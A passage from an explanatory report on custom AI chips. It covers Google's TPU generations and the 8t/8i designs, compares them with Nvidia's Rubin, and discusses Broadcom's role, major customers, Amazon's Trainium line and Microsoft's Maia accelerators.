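The K80 was a fairly weak chip to compare the TPU against. It dated from 2014, and Nvidia had already released the much faster P100 by the time the paper appeared. The K80 used longer floating-point numbers, while the TPU used 8-bit integers, which need far less circuitry. Google had also turned off the K80's boost mode, because running it constantly would have required more power and cooling.

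Slow memory was a serious weakness of the TPU. The chip could read only 34 gigabytes a second, compared with 160 for the K80, and averaged 23% of its peak speed. In the team's simulations, switching to the K80's type of memory roughly tripled the TPU's speed.

### From the second TPU to Ironwood

In 2017, Google's second TPU fixed the memory problem by switching to high-bandwidth memory. It also added floating-point arithmetic and direct links between chips, so it could be used for training. The links form a torus, a grid in which each chip connects to its neighbours and chips on one edge connect to those on the opposite edge. Cloud customers could rent the second TPU from 2018.

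The table gives Google's own figures for the main versions. Speeds are in trillions of operations a second.

| Version | Year announced | Peak speed | Memory per chip | Largest linked cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v2 | 2017 | 45 (16-bit) | 16 GB | 256 chips |
| v3 | 2018 | 123 (16-bit) | 32 GB | 1,024 chips |
| v4 | 2021 | 275 (16-bit) | 32 GB | 4,096 chips |
| v5p | 2023 | 459 (16-bit) | 95 GB | 8,960 chips |
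| v6e, Trillium | 2024 | 918 (16-bit) | 32 GB | 256 chips |
| v7, Ironwood | 2025 | 4,614 (8-bit) | 192 GB | 9,216 chips |
| 8t | 2026 | 12,600 (4-bit) | 216 GB | 9,600 chips |
| 8i | 2026 | 10,100 (4-bit) | 288 GB | 1,152 chips |

Part of this growth comes from using 4-bit instead of 8-bit numbers. Google says 4-bit arithmetic doubles the speed of the 8t's matrix unit, so with 8-bit numbers the chip should manage about 6,300 trillion operations a second. That is 1.4 times Ironwood's speed, compared with the 2.7-fold increase shown in the table.

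With Ironwood, TPUs moved beyond Google's own buildings. Google announced the chip in April 2025 and offered a preview that November, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). Ironwood accounts for most of the TPUs that outside customers have received so far.

### TPU 8t and 8i

In April 2026 Google announced two TPUs at once for the first time. The TPU 8t is mainly for training large models, and the TPU 8i is for running them and for reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and learns from their scores. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) is Google's account of the designs.

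The 8i has 384 megabytes of on-chip memory, three times as much as Ironwood, so it can keep more of a conversation's working data close to the arithmetic units. It also has a new circuit that combines results from different cores, a step that otherwise delays every token.

The 8i also has a different network. In a torus of 8 by 8 by 16 chips, data going to the farthest chip crosses half of each ring, which takes 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops. A torus suits training, where chips mostly exchange data with their neighbours, but in a mixture-of-experts model any chip may need to send a token to any other. Google therefore connected the 8i chips in fully linked groups of 32, with direct optical links between the groups, so the longest route takes seven hops. A full pod has 36 groups, or 1,152 chips, of which up to 1,024 are active at a time.

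The 8t keeps the torus. Its memory runs at 6.5 terabytes a second, slower than Ironwood's 7.4, apparently because Google accepted slower parts to improve yield and reduce cost (Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks*).

In November Google added two TPU variants, according to EconoTimes' *Google Adds Two TPU Systems for Sensitive Data and Large AI Workloads* (2026). The 8i Max puts two 8i chips in one package. The 8tx, aimed at governments and regulated companies, combines the 8t with AMD processors that protect data and model weights during use. According to LeMagIT's *Puces IA : Google élargit sa gamme de TPU, pour les entreprises* (2026), both are better suited to private data centres than to the cloud. Google Cloud's product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, still listed all four versions as "coming soon" in November.

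### How the TPUs compare with Vera Rubin

The table compares Google's figures for its chips with Nvidia's for the Rubin GPU. Nvidia first announced a memory speed of 22 terabytes a second for Rubin, but the table uses the lower figure from Nvidia's October 2026 specification, as reproduced by the cloud company CUDO Compute.

| Per chip | TPU 8t | TPU 8i | Nvidia Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 4-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | 12,600 | 10,100 | 35,000 in training, 50,000 in inference |
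| Memory | 216 GB | 288 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory speed | 6.5 TB a second | 8.6 TB a second | 19.2 TB a second |
| Chips in one linked cluster | 9,600 | up to 1,024 active | 72 |

Per chip, Rubin is about 2.2 times as fast as the 8i for text generation, where memory speed matters most. In training, its peak speed is 2.8 times that of the 8t.

Google's advantage is the number of chips it can link. A cluster of 9,600 TPU 8t chips has a peak of 121 billion billion operations a second, as much as about 48 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks, which customers have to connect through a slower network. But Nvidia's links within each rack are faster than Google's, so Google's larger clusters are most useful for jobs that need thousands of chips, such as training a frontier model.

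Hock Tan, the chief executive of Google's chip partner Broadcom, said in September that the 8i's performance is "comparable, if not surpasses" that of Vera Rubin (Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*). The specifications don't support that claim when one chip is compared with the other. It could be true of performance per dollar or for particular AI models, but Tan was promoting his own company's product and gave no test results.

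Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, independently tested Ironwood for SemiAnalysis against Nvidia's B200 and B300, using an open model with 397 billion weights in 8-bit form. When each user received 20 tokens a second, Ironwood processed 9,364 tokens a second per chip, about 5% more than either GPU. But users waited an average of 5.4 seconds for the first token, compared with 3.8 on the B200 and 2.4 on the B300. At most of the faster response speeds, Nvidia's chips processed more tokens. Ironwood's main advantage is its lower price, which in this test gave it up to 50% more output per dollar than the B200.

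That is a strong result for a chip competing outside Google for the first time, but the conditions favoured it. Google had spent hundreds of engineering hours on tuning, starting with this model. Nvidia's chips also stay ahead when they use 4-bit numbers, which Ironwood cannot do, though with some loss of quality. The 8i does support 4-bit arithmetic, so testing it against Vera Rubin would be more informative.

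### What Google, Broadcom and TSMC each do

Google designs the chip's architecture, including its arithmetic units, memory and network, and writes the compiler. Broadcom turns the design into a physical layout for manufacturing, adds its own circuits for fast links between chips, and orders and delivers the finished parts. TSMC manufactures the silicon and packages it with memory. Broadcom's executives told analysts in June that it sells "only chips", not racks (MarketBeat, *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026), so Google has to arrange the boards, cooling and racks separately.

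Broadcom was Google's only design partner for TPUs from 2015 until the Taiwanese company MediaTek joined it for the eighth generation. According to press reports in April, MediaTek was working on the 8i and Broadcom on the 8t. But in September Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said that Broadcom was shipping the 8i and that MediaTek's 8t was behind it despite an earlier start. Tan would know which chip Broadcom makes, so the April reports were probably wrong.

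A second partner gives Google more bargaining power. Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, estimated that it could cut the cost of a chip by up to 30%, Tom's Hardware reports. Heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* reports that Google is also negotiating with a third design company, Marvell. Broadcom still has an agreement to develop and supply TPUs until at least 2031. Tan describes Google's commitment as a very substantial dollar amount but accepts that Google will also use other suppliers.

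Broadcom's AI revenue has grown quickly, from about $20 billion in all of 2025 to $10.8 billion in the quarter to early May 2026 and $16.7 billion in the quarter to 2 August. Broadcom expects $58 billion for its full fiscal year, then about $115 billion in 2027 and $230 billion in 2028, and says it has secured the supply for both years (CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026)). These totals include network equipment and the chips it makes for Meta and OpenAI, so its TPU sales are lower. Broadcom's next results are due on 9 December.

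### How many TPUs Google gets

Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled in a single quarter of 2026, to about 800,000 chips, or 2 million H100-equivalents. Broadcom's revenue from custom accelerators appears to have grown almost as much. Network products made up almost 40% of its AI revenue in the quarter to May, leaving about $6.6 billion for accelerators. In the next quarter, accelerator revenue rose about 85% to $12.2 billion, or 73% of AI revenue, and most of it came from TPUs.

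Google does not publish production targets, so the plans attributed to it are analysts' forecasts, which have risen quickly. *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling* (Peddie) quotes one set of forecasts of 4 million TPUs in 2026, 5 million in 2027 and 7 million in 2028. By August, a new forecast for 2027 had reached 8.8 million (Duprey, 2026, *Google TPU Volume Could Triple to 8.8 Million by 2027*). At the rate of the third quarter of 2026, Google would receive 3.2 million a year.

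The highest forecast comes from the Taiwanese broker Fubon, which expects Google to deploy 12 to 15 million ninth-generation TPUs by 2028. It expects Nvidia to ship 12.4 million data-centre GPUs that year, up from 8.2 million in 2026. TechSpot's *Google plans to produce up to 15 million AI chips by 2028* (2026) labels the forecast a rumour.

Even if Fubon is right, equal numbers of chips would not mean equal computing power. With 8-bit numbers, a Rubin GPU has about 2.8 times the peak speed of a TPU 8t. If that ratio held in 2028 and each company shipped 12.4 million chips, Google would supply about 26% of their combined computing power. The ninth-generation TPU will have four processor dies in each package, which could narrow the gap, but Nvidia plans larger chips too.

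Production on this scale may exceed what TSMC can package. Fubon's analysts think Intel's factories could help, and TechSpot cites reports that Google tested Intel's packaging and that Intel has since won orders for millions of TPUs. Intel's method is not directly compatible with TSMC's, so Google would have to choose between them early in each chip's design.

Google is also releasing TPUs more often. It went from a new chip every two years to two in one year, and in September *Google outlines AI compute expansion, speeds TPU cycle to 6 months* (Lin, 2026) reported a further acceleration. If Google can keep up this pace, Nvidia's yearly releases will no longer give it an advantage over TPUs, although frequent new designs also mean more work for everyone who writes software for TPUs.

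### Selling TPUs to other companies

IEEE ComSoc's *Google's TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* lists three ways Google makes money from TPUs. Customers can rent them in Google's cloud, buy whole systems for their own data centres, or use them through a cloud company Google set up with the investment firm Blackstone. In recent months Google has also agreed to sell TPU capacity through Oracle, a competing cloud company, and it expects to add more distributors (财联社's *谷歌基础设施负责人：公司预计将建立更多合作伙伴关系来销售其TPU芯片* (2026)). Google increasingly sells the TPU like a merchant chip, though it remains a custom chip by design.

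Anthropic is by far the largest outside customer. Its commitments have grown in stages:

- In October 2025 it secured access to up to a million TPUs, with well over a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026, in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars. It is buying about 400,000 of these chips outright and renting about 600,000 from Google, according to Ibarra and colleagues.
- In April 2026 it committed to about 3.5 gigawatts more from 2027. Broadcom has since put the figure at 5 gigawatts, all of it TPU 8i.
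- Broadcom says Anthropic could add another 10 gigawatts in 2028, which is a forecast and not yet an order.

A million Ironwood chips provide the computing power of 2.3 million H100s and need a little over a gigawatt. At that efficiency, 5 gigawatts would power about 10 million H100-equivalents, equal to half of the world's installed AI capacity at the end of 2025. The 8i should provide more computing power per watt.

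Anthropic is paying for its first gigawatt partly with outside money. Broadcom has set up a programme with the investment firms Blackstone and Apollo to finance more than 20 gigawatts for Anthropic and OpenAI by the end of 2028. It closed the first $35 billion in June. The programme makes it easier for a fast-growing company to order TPUs, much as Nvidia's guarantees do for GPUs, but most of the capital comes from investors that don't make chips.

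Meta signed a multi-year agreement worth billions of dollars to rent TPUs. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate of 500,000 to 800,000 TPUs by 2027 if early tests go well. By October 2026 Meta was using TPUs in its own data centres to serve models to its users, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google's TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. Meta created PyTorch and employs many kernel specialists, so its success doesn't show that an ordinary company could do the same. Other customers include the trading firm Citadel Securities and Apple, which runs part of its Siri assistant on TPUs in Google's cloud.

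So far these sales have produced little revenue compared with Nvidia's. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said that sales of TPU systems contributed meaningfully to its cloud revenue of $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but gave no figure. It expects to receive most of the money from its early supply agreements in 2027. Brian Nowak, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, expects system sales to grow from 0.3 gigawatts in the second half of 2026 to 3.2 gigawatts in 2027 and 4.2 gigawatts in 2028. Nowak forecasts related revenue of $84 billion for 2027, which is less than the $107.6 billion Nvidia's data-centre business took in during its latest quarter.

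### What limits the TPU

Google needs TPUs for its own models and services, and its researchers can't use the ones it sells. *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026) reported that in July Google was still keeping most of them. Some observers have blamed outside sales for Google falling behind its rivals in AI. Amin Vahdat, who runs Google's AI infrastructure, rejected this on 1 December and said that keeping its research at the frontier remains the priority, according to 金融界's *谷歌AI基础设施首席技术官否认对外出售TPU是落后原因，称将签更多这类分销合作* (2026). Buyers could reasonably conclude that Google will serve itself first when chips are short.

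Supply also depends on data centres and power, not only on chips. Tan says demand exceeds Broadcom's forecast for 2027, and that Broadcom could ship significantly more if it were sure customers' data centres would be ready. Vahdat says Google has to predict its needs two to four years ahead because power takes so long to arrange, and that it would do much better if it had to predict only 12 to 18 months ahead.

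The TPU's software is improving quickly but still has gaps. TorchTPU, which lets PyTorch programs run directly on TPUs, was in private testing in early September and has since become open source. Developers can now keep most of their PyTorch code, but they still need kernels written specifically for the TPU to get the best performance. Small details can matter a lot. Google's engineers saved about 80 microseconds per layer in a DeepSeek model by merging two data transfers into one, which adds up to about 4.6 milliseconds per token over 58 layers.

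Google's outside customers also lack some of the software that its own teams use. For years, Google has run prompt processing and text generation on separate groups of TPUs, but Ibarra and colleagues found that the public version of the software for this was not yet fully optimized. They expect the gap to close within months. Until it does, customers without Anthropic's or Meta's engineers will get less from a TPU than Google does. New open models are also likely to run well on Nvidia's chips first, because developers of the main serving programs concentrate on those chips when a model launches.

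Another obstacle is that Google competes with most of the companies that could buy TPUs in large numbers. Amazon and Microsoft are its rivals in cloud computing, OpenAI and Anthropic in AI models, and Meta in advertising. A rival that builds its service on TPUs depends on Google for repairs, software and the next generation of chips. OpenAI said in mid-2025 that it was testing TPUs but had no plans to use them at scale, and it has since developed its own chip with Broadcom.

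The deals with Meta, Oracle and Anthropic show that this reluctance has limits, at least while computing power is scarce. Anthropic is a special case because Google owns part of it. Anthropic also protects itself by owning many of the TPUs it uses and by using chips from Nvidia, Amazon and AMD. Broadcom expects Anthropic to overtake Google as its largest customer for custom accelerators in 2027. The TPU's growth outside Google therefore depends heavily on one company, and Nvidia could regain considerable market share if Anthropic's demand slowed or moved elsewhere.

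Google remains a large customer of Nvidia. Many of its cloud customers have software written for Nvidia's chips, so it was among the first buyers of Vera Rubin racks, which it rents out as A5X. Most of Google's own computing capacity is in TPUs, but its cloud business is growing at over 100% a year, and Nvidia benefits from part of that growth.

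## Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips

Trainium, Amazon's main AI chip, provided about 6% of the AI computing capacity sold in the third quarter of 2025, behind only Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Few customers wanted the early versions. Amazon has since filled very large data centres with Trainium, mostly for Anthropic, and OpenAI has committed to using it from 2027. Even so, most of the AI capacity Amazon adds comes from Nvidia.

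### Annapurna Labs and Graviton

In January 2015 Amazon bought Annapurna Labs, an Israeli chip start-up, for a reported $350 million. Annapurna later designed Nitro cards, which take over networking and security work from a server's main processor. In 2018 Amazon introduced Graviton, a general-purpose processor also designed by Annapurna. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), rents it out alongside processors from Intel and AMD.

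Amazon hopes its AI chips will repeat Graviton's success. In his 2026 letter to shareholders, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy wrote that Graviton gives up to 40% more performance per dollar than rival processors, and that 98% of the 1,000 largest customers of AWS's computer rental service use it. The 98% could include customers that run only one small program on Graviton. AWS gave a more useful figure in late 2024, saying that Graviton made up more than half of the processor capacity it had added over two years.

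But switching to Graviton is much easier than switching to Trainium. Most business software runs on Graviton with few changes, while fast AI software needs kernels tuned for each chip. Intel was also struggling with manufacturing delays when Graviton appeared, and Nvidia has had no comparable trouble.

### Early chips and complaints

Annapurna's first AI chip, Inferentia, reached customers in December 2019. It was built to run the fairly small models of the time and used ordinary memory instead of HBM. The first Trainium followed in October 2022. Inferentia2, released in 2023, was nearly the same chip as Trainium. Amazon has since concentrated on Trainium for both training and inference.

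The table gives Amazon's figures, with Trainium3's memory taken from Introl's *Amazon's Trainium3 throws down the gauntlet in the AI chip wars*. Trainium4's figures are Trainium3's multiplied by the gains Amazon has announced. Speeds are in trillions of operations per second.

| Chip | Available | Peak speed | Memory | Memory speed | Largest linked system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferentia | 2019 | 128 (8-bit) | 8 GB | 0.05 TB a second | 16 chips |
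| Trainium | 2022 | 190 (16-bit) | 32 GB | 0.8 TB a second | 16 chips |
| Inferentia2 | 2023 | 190 (16-bit) | 32 GB | 0.8 TB a second | 12 chips |
| Trainium2 | 2024 | 1,299 (8-bit) | 96 GB | 2.9 TB a second | 64 chips |
| Trainium3 | 2025 | 2,517 (8-bit) | 144 GB | 4.9 TB a second | 144 chips |
| Trainium4 | second half of 2027 | about 25,000 (4-bit) | 288 GB | about 24.5 TB a second | 1,152 chips |

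AWS customers used Trainium only 0.5% as much as they used Nvidia's GPUs in 2023, according to an internal document that Business Insider described in 2024. Business Insider later reported on another document, from July 2025, that recorded complaints from AI developers. Cohere had found Trainium and Trainium2 slower than Nvidia's H100, with very little capacity available and frequent interruptions. Stability AI had also found them less competitive on speed and cost.

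Software was a large part of the problem. PyTorch programs used to run on Trainium through Google's XLA compiler, which collected a series of operations before running any of them. Researchers had to mark in their code where each series ended, and they couldn't use PyTorch's standard tools for splitting a model across chips. According to *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* (Chen and Patel, 2026), this put off many people who had written their code for GPUs.

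AWS is now replacing that route with TorchNeuron, which makes Trainium a native PyTorch device, much as TorchTPU does for Google's chips. AWS hired the engineer who had led Google's project. In theory, most programs need only the word "cuda" changed to "neuron". Chen and Patel tried TorchNeuron on Trainium3 for a couple of weeks and liked it, but they found two bugs and judged it nowhere near as mature as CUDA. AWS allocates up to 80,000 processor cores to automated testing, so it seems unlikely to face the shortage of test hardware that holds back AMD's software.

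### A modest chip in large numbers

Trainium2 came out two years after the H100 and has about two-thirds of its arithmetic speed. Amazon gave up less on memory, which matters most for generating text. Trainium2's memory is 87% as fast as the H100's and holds 20% more.

A cloud company cares more about the cost of a whole data centre's output than the speed of one chip. If two slower chips do the same work as one fast chip and cost less to buy and run, they are the better purchase. But a model spread over more chips has to move more data between them, so the links have to be fast. Patel, Nishball and Chu (2025), in *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive*, describe Trainium3 as a system optimized for performance relative to its total cost of ownership.

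Trainium3, Amazon's first AI chip made with TSMC's 3-nanometre process, has about half the 8-bit speed of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator*. Amazon makes up for this by linking 144 of them, compared with 72 GPUs in Nvidia's GB300 rack, so both systems reach about 360,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Amazon's system has about 23% more total memory speed (144 × 4.9 terabytes a second, compared with 72 × 8). But Nvidia's is about three times as fast with 4-bit numbers, because Trainium3 processes them no faster than 8-bit ones.

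NAND Research's *AWS Trainium3* repeats Amazon's claim that the new system has 4.4 times the computing power of the largest Trainium2 system. More than half of that gain comes from using more chips, since the new system has 2.25 times as many and each is 1.94 times as fast.

Amazon also changed how the chips connect. The 64 chips of the largest Trainium2 system form a torus, as Google's training TPUs do, so data may need six hops to reach the farthest chip. Like Nvidia's racks, the 144-chip Trainium3 system uses switches, which suit mixture-of-experts models better.

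Trainium's basic unit of work is a block of a matrix. Nvidia first designed its GPUs around threads and later added circuits for blocks. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) reports tests in which Trainium3 reached its full memory speed even with small transfers, while Nvidia's GPUs could not. It also says that Trainium's design used to make software for the chip very hard to write, but no longer does.

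### Project Rainier

Project Rainier is a cluster of Trainium2 chips that AWS built for Anthropic. AWS announced it in December 2024 and opened it in October 2025 with nearly 500,000 chips, equivalent to about 330,000 H100s. The cluster spans several US data centres, and its main site is near New Carlisle, Indiana, where Amazon plans 30 buildings. At the opening, Amazon said it expected Anthropic to be using more than a million Trainium2 chips, in Rainier and elsewhere, by the end of 2025.

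Anthropic uses Trainium to train its Claude models and to run them for customers. Chen and Patel say that Anthropic's work on Trainium2 and Trainium3 includes inference and the trial answers that a model generates during reinforcement learning. Generating those answers is part of training, but the chip does the same work as in inference. Researchers who test new model designs need software that supports many unusual operations, and Trainium used to be a poor choice for them. Anthropic's heavy use of Trainium is therefore stronger evidence that the chip suits inference than that it suits research.

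### Who has committed to Trainium

If Anthropic was using a million of the 1.4 million Trainium2 chips that Amazon disclosed in February 2026, it accounted for about 70% of them. Anthropic also accounts for up to 71% of the two largest future commitments. Amazon (2026) announced in April that Anthropic would secure up to 5 gigawatts of current and future Trainium chips, and that OpenAI had committed to about 2 gigawatts, starting in 2027.

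Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic in 2023 and 2024, and its holdings produced a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026. In February 2026 it agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. The two companies' orders are therefore weaker evidence of Trainium's appeal than orders from unconnected buyers would be. Still, Anthropic has years of experience with Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, and it would probably not order several more gigawatts of a chip that worked badly.

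Uber is training some of its models on Trainium3. Meta's April agreement with AWS is for Graviton processors, so it provides little evidence about demand for Trainium.

Many other customers use Trainium without choosing it, by sending text to a model through Bedrock, AWS's inference service. Their own software never runs on the AI chip, so they don't need CUDA. Bedrock does most of its inference on Trainium, and the number of tokens it processed grew nearly 17-fold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to Amazon. Bedrock is probably Amazon's best way to reach small customers, who have the most trouble moving their own code.

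Jassy wrote in the shareholder letter that Trainium2 had largely sold out, Trainium3 was nearly fully subscribed and customers had already reserved much of Trainium4. Prospective buyers may now find it harder to get the chips than to move their software to them.

### How much Amazon earns from its chips

Amazon described Trainium2 as a multibillion-dollar business in October 2025, according to CRN's *Amazon CEO Explains Layoffs, Buying ‘A Lot Of Nvidia,’ AI Chip Innovation* (2025). In 2026 it has given a combined annual run rate, which scales recent revenue up to a full year, for Trainium, Graviton and Nitro. This passed $20 billion in April and $25 billion by July, growing more than 100% a year (Chen, 2026, *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate*).

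These figures count what customers pay to rent the chips through AWS. Jassy calls the April figure an understatement and estimates the run rate would be about $50 billion if the chip business sold this year's output to AWS and other companies. That is about 12% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at its latest quarterly rate, and it includes Graviton, which is not an AI accelerator.

Trainium's revenue must be well below the $20 billion total, because all of AWS's AI revenue had a run rate of just over $15 billion in the first quarter, and that presumably includes rented Nvidia GPUs. Graviton and Nitro probably brought in much of the total.

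Google's cloud chief, Thomas Kurian, says Google's TPU business is more than twice the size of the next-largest hyperscaler chip business, according to IEEE ComSoc. The next-largest is presumably Amazon's, but Kurian gave no figures, and the two companies count chip revenue differently.

### Price-performance claims and outside tests

Jassy says Trainium2 gave about 30% more performance per dollar than comparable GPUs, and that Trainium3 gives 30% to 40% more than Trainium2. If both claims are right, Trainium3 gives about 1.7 to 1.8 times the performance per dollar of comparable GPUs from Trainium2's time. Nvidia has released faster chips since then, so Trainium3's advantage over current GPUs could be much smaller.

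On 27 November 2026, Chen and colleagues published the best evidence from outside Amazon, using a SemiAnalysis test called AgentX that replays real sessions in which AI agents write code. According to Faisal (2026), in *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark*, the first set of data came from 393 sessions, and the median request had about 142,000 tokens of input but only 444 of output. At every response speed, Trainium3 did more work per dollar than every other chip in the comparison except Vera Rubin. It did up to 2.28 times as much work per dollar as Nvidia's GB300.

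The result is impressive for a chip line with Trainium's history, but Amazon submitted the results itself and its engineers helped validate the experiments. Trainium3 also still needs to shorten users' wait for the first token.

The test compares the cost of owning and running each system. Amazon pays close to production cost for its own chips, while the price of an Nvidia system includes Nvidia's gross margin of about 75%. AWS can keep part of the difference as profit, so its customers may save much less than the test suggests.

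### Why Amazon still buys Nvidia's chips

AWS has the world's largest fleet of Nvidia GPUs and will add 2 million more over the next two years, according to its chief executive, Matt Garman (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*). In April Amazon said it had received more than 2.1 million AI chips over the previous 12 months, over half of them Trainium. Most of the Trainium chips were probably Trainium2, each with about 0.67 times the computing power of an Nvidia H100. If most of the other chips were Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, Nvidia supplied roughly 70% to 80% of the new computing capacity.

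In October, Jassy said that AWS was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds (Millward, 2026, in *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). That is about 2.25 million a year, only slightly more than before, so most of the growth in AWS's AI capacity must now come from faster chips.

According to The Next Platform's *AWS “Bullish” On Homegrown Trainium AI Accelerators*, AWS uses its own accelerators for its AI services and offers GPUs to customers who want raw capacity to build on. Many of those customers have CUDA software and could rent GPUs from another cloud company if AWS stopped offering them. Jassy expects demand to exceed AWS's capacity through 2027 (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q2 Earnings*). For now, new Trainium chips therefore often add to Amazon's Nvidia purchases instead of replacing them.

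### Trainium3SR, Trainium4 and sales outside AWS

On 1 December 2026 AWS introduced Trainium3SR, a version of Trainium3 for very fast inference (Dotson (2026), in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*). Like Groq's chips, it relies on memory on the processor itself. Amazon designed it alongside Ergo, an open model that uses 55 billion weights for each token, and says the pair can produce 2,200 tokens a second. If each weight takes one byte and is read once per token, that speed requires reading 121 terabytes a second, about as much as the memory of 25 ordinary Trainium3 chips can deliver.

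Amazon has also raised the targets it set a year ago for Trainium4, from six to ten times Trainium3's computing speed and from four to five times its memory speed, according to 凤凰网's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026). AI agents helped by running hundreds of experiments on the chip's power use, which cut months of work to less than a week and made one important circuit 30% more efficient. About half of the tenfold gain probably comes from faster handling of 4-bit numbers.

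Trainium4's memory should be faster than that of Nvidia's Rubin GPU, at 24.5 terabytes a second compared with 19.2, but its peak 4-bit speed will be only about half of Rubin's in inference. It is due about a year after Rubin, when Nvidia plans to release Rubin Ultra. Garman also says Trainium4 will be twice as power-efficient as Trainium3. If that refers to the same 4-bit arithmetic, in which Trainium4 will be ten times as fast as Trainium3, each chip will use about five times as much power. That would be a big change from Amazon's approach of using large numbers of modest chips.

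In December 2025 AWS said it was designing Trainium4 to support Nvidia's NVLink Fusion. This would let Amazon use the same rack design for Trainium4 and Nvidia's GPUs, and Nvidia would earn some revenue as Trainium grew. The 1,152-chip system that AWS described a year later uses Amazon's own connection, NeuronLink, so an NVLink version would presumably be a separate option.

Amazon now intends to sell Trainium for use outside AWS by the end of 2027, according to 华尔街见闻's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (2026), a Chinese report on the October earnings call. Amazon prepared for this in December 2025 by moving Annapurna out of AWS and into a group that reports directly to Jassy. Xie, Ahmad and Chu argue in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (2026) that Nvidia's high prices leave Amazon plenty of room to undercut it. However, if chips are still scarce in 2027, Amazon will mostly be selling chips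 that AWS could have rented out, so the sales will do little to reduce Nvidia's share until Amazon can increase production.

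## Microsoft, Apple, Meta and OpenAI: large buyers with chips of their own

Google and Amazon deploy their own AI chips by the million. Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI also design their own, but still do most of their data-centre computing on other companies' chips, mainly Nvidia's. Apple's chips run AI on phones and computers, and Apple has relied on Google's chips to train its models.

The four companies' plans for their own chips are much larger than what they have installed.

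| Company | Planned or contracted | In use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Several gigawatts of Maia chips, starting in 2027 | Maia 200 in Iowa and Arizona, number not disclosed |
| Apple | A server chip, according to press reports | Servers with Apple's own computer chips, number not disclosed |
| Meta | Four new versions of MTIA by the end of 2027 | Hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips, mostly small early versions |
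| OpenAI | 10 gigawatts with Broadcom, of which 1.3 are due in 2027 | First chips shipped, with deployment planned to begin by the end of the year |

### Microsoft

Microsoft announced its first AI accelerator, Maia 100, in November 2023. The company had reportedly started work on the chip in 2019, before language models were an important product. Microsoft reportedly designed Maia 100 more for image processing than for generative AI, and the chip never ran the company's AI services at scale, according to Tom's Hardware.

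Its successor, Maia 200, came out in January 2026, about six months late. OpenAI, whose models the chip was meant to run, had asked for design changes that made it unstable in simulations, and the chip team had lost staff. The delay was significant because Nvidia releases new products every year. Maia 200 reads its memory at 7 terabytes a second, but Nvidia had already been selling Blackwell chips that read theirs at 8 terabytes a second for about a year.

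*Deep dive into the Maia 200 architecture* (Dighe and Levin, 2026) describes Maia 200 as Microsoft's first chip optimized specifically for inference. It can do 10,100 trillion operations a second with 4-bit numbers, half as many with 8-bit numbers and about 1,260 trillion with 16-bit numbers. The 16-bit speed is a little over half that of Nvidia's B200, which makes Maia 200 a poor choice for training. Microsoft also saved money on the network. Direct links between each chip and three neighbours carry the heaviest traffic, and switches connecting up to 6,144 chips carry the rest. Dighe and Levin say that inference needs less synchronization between chips than training does, so Microsoft could leave out the extra network that a training cluster requires.

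Microsoft said that Maia 200 has three times the 4-bit performance of Amazon's Trainium3 and more 8-bit performance than Google's seventh-generation TPU, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Introduces Maia 200, Its Most Powerful AI Chip Yet*. The published peak speeds support both claims, but Trainium3 handles 4-bit numbers no faster than 8-bit ones, and the lead over the TPU is less than 10%. Microsoft's more important claim is that Maia 200 gives 30% more performance per dollar than the newest hardware then in its data centres. The company did not name that hardware or publish a test, and it has since begun installing Nvidia's much faster Vera Rubin racks.

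Microsoft first deployed its Maia 200 chip near Des Moines, Iowa, and All About Circuits lists a second site in Phoenix, Arizona. Microsoft has used the chip for its Copilot assistant, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and its own model team. In January it also named Foundry, the service through which businesses build on AI models, as one of the chip's uses. According to *Microsoft builds Maia 300 for inference* (Peddie, 2026), Foundry was not yet using the chip in October but was due to start by the end of the year.

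Microsoft announced Maia 300 that month and plans to deploy it from 2027. The chip has 288 gigabytes of memory and reads it at 18 terabytes a second. *Microsoft debuts multichiplet Maia 300 inference accelerator* (Deutscher, 2026) puts this speed about 20% below that of Nvidia's Rubin, but Nvidia's October specification lists 19.2 terabytes a second for Rubin, which makes the gap only 6%.

A Maia 300 rack holds 96 chips, twice as many as a Maia 200 rack, and Microsoft expects it to produce up to seven times as many tokens. Peddie calculates that the rack has five times the total memory speed, which accounts for most of the gain.

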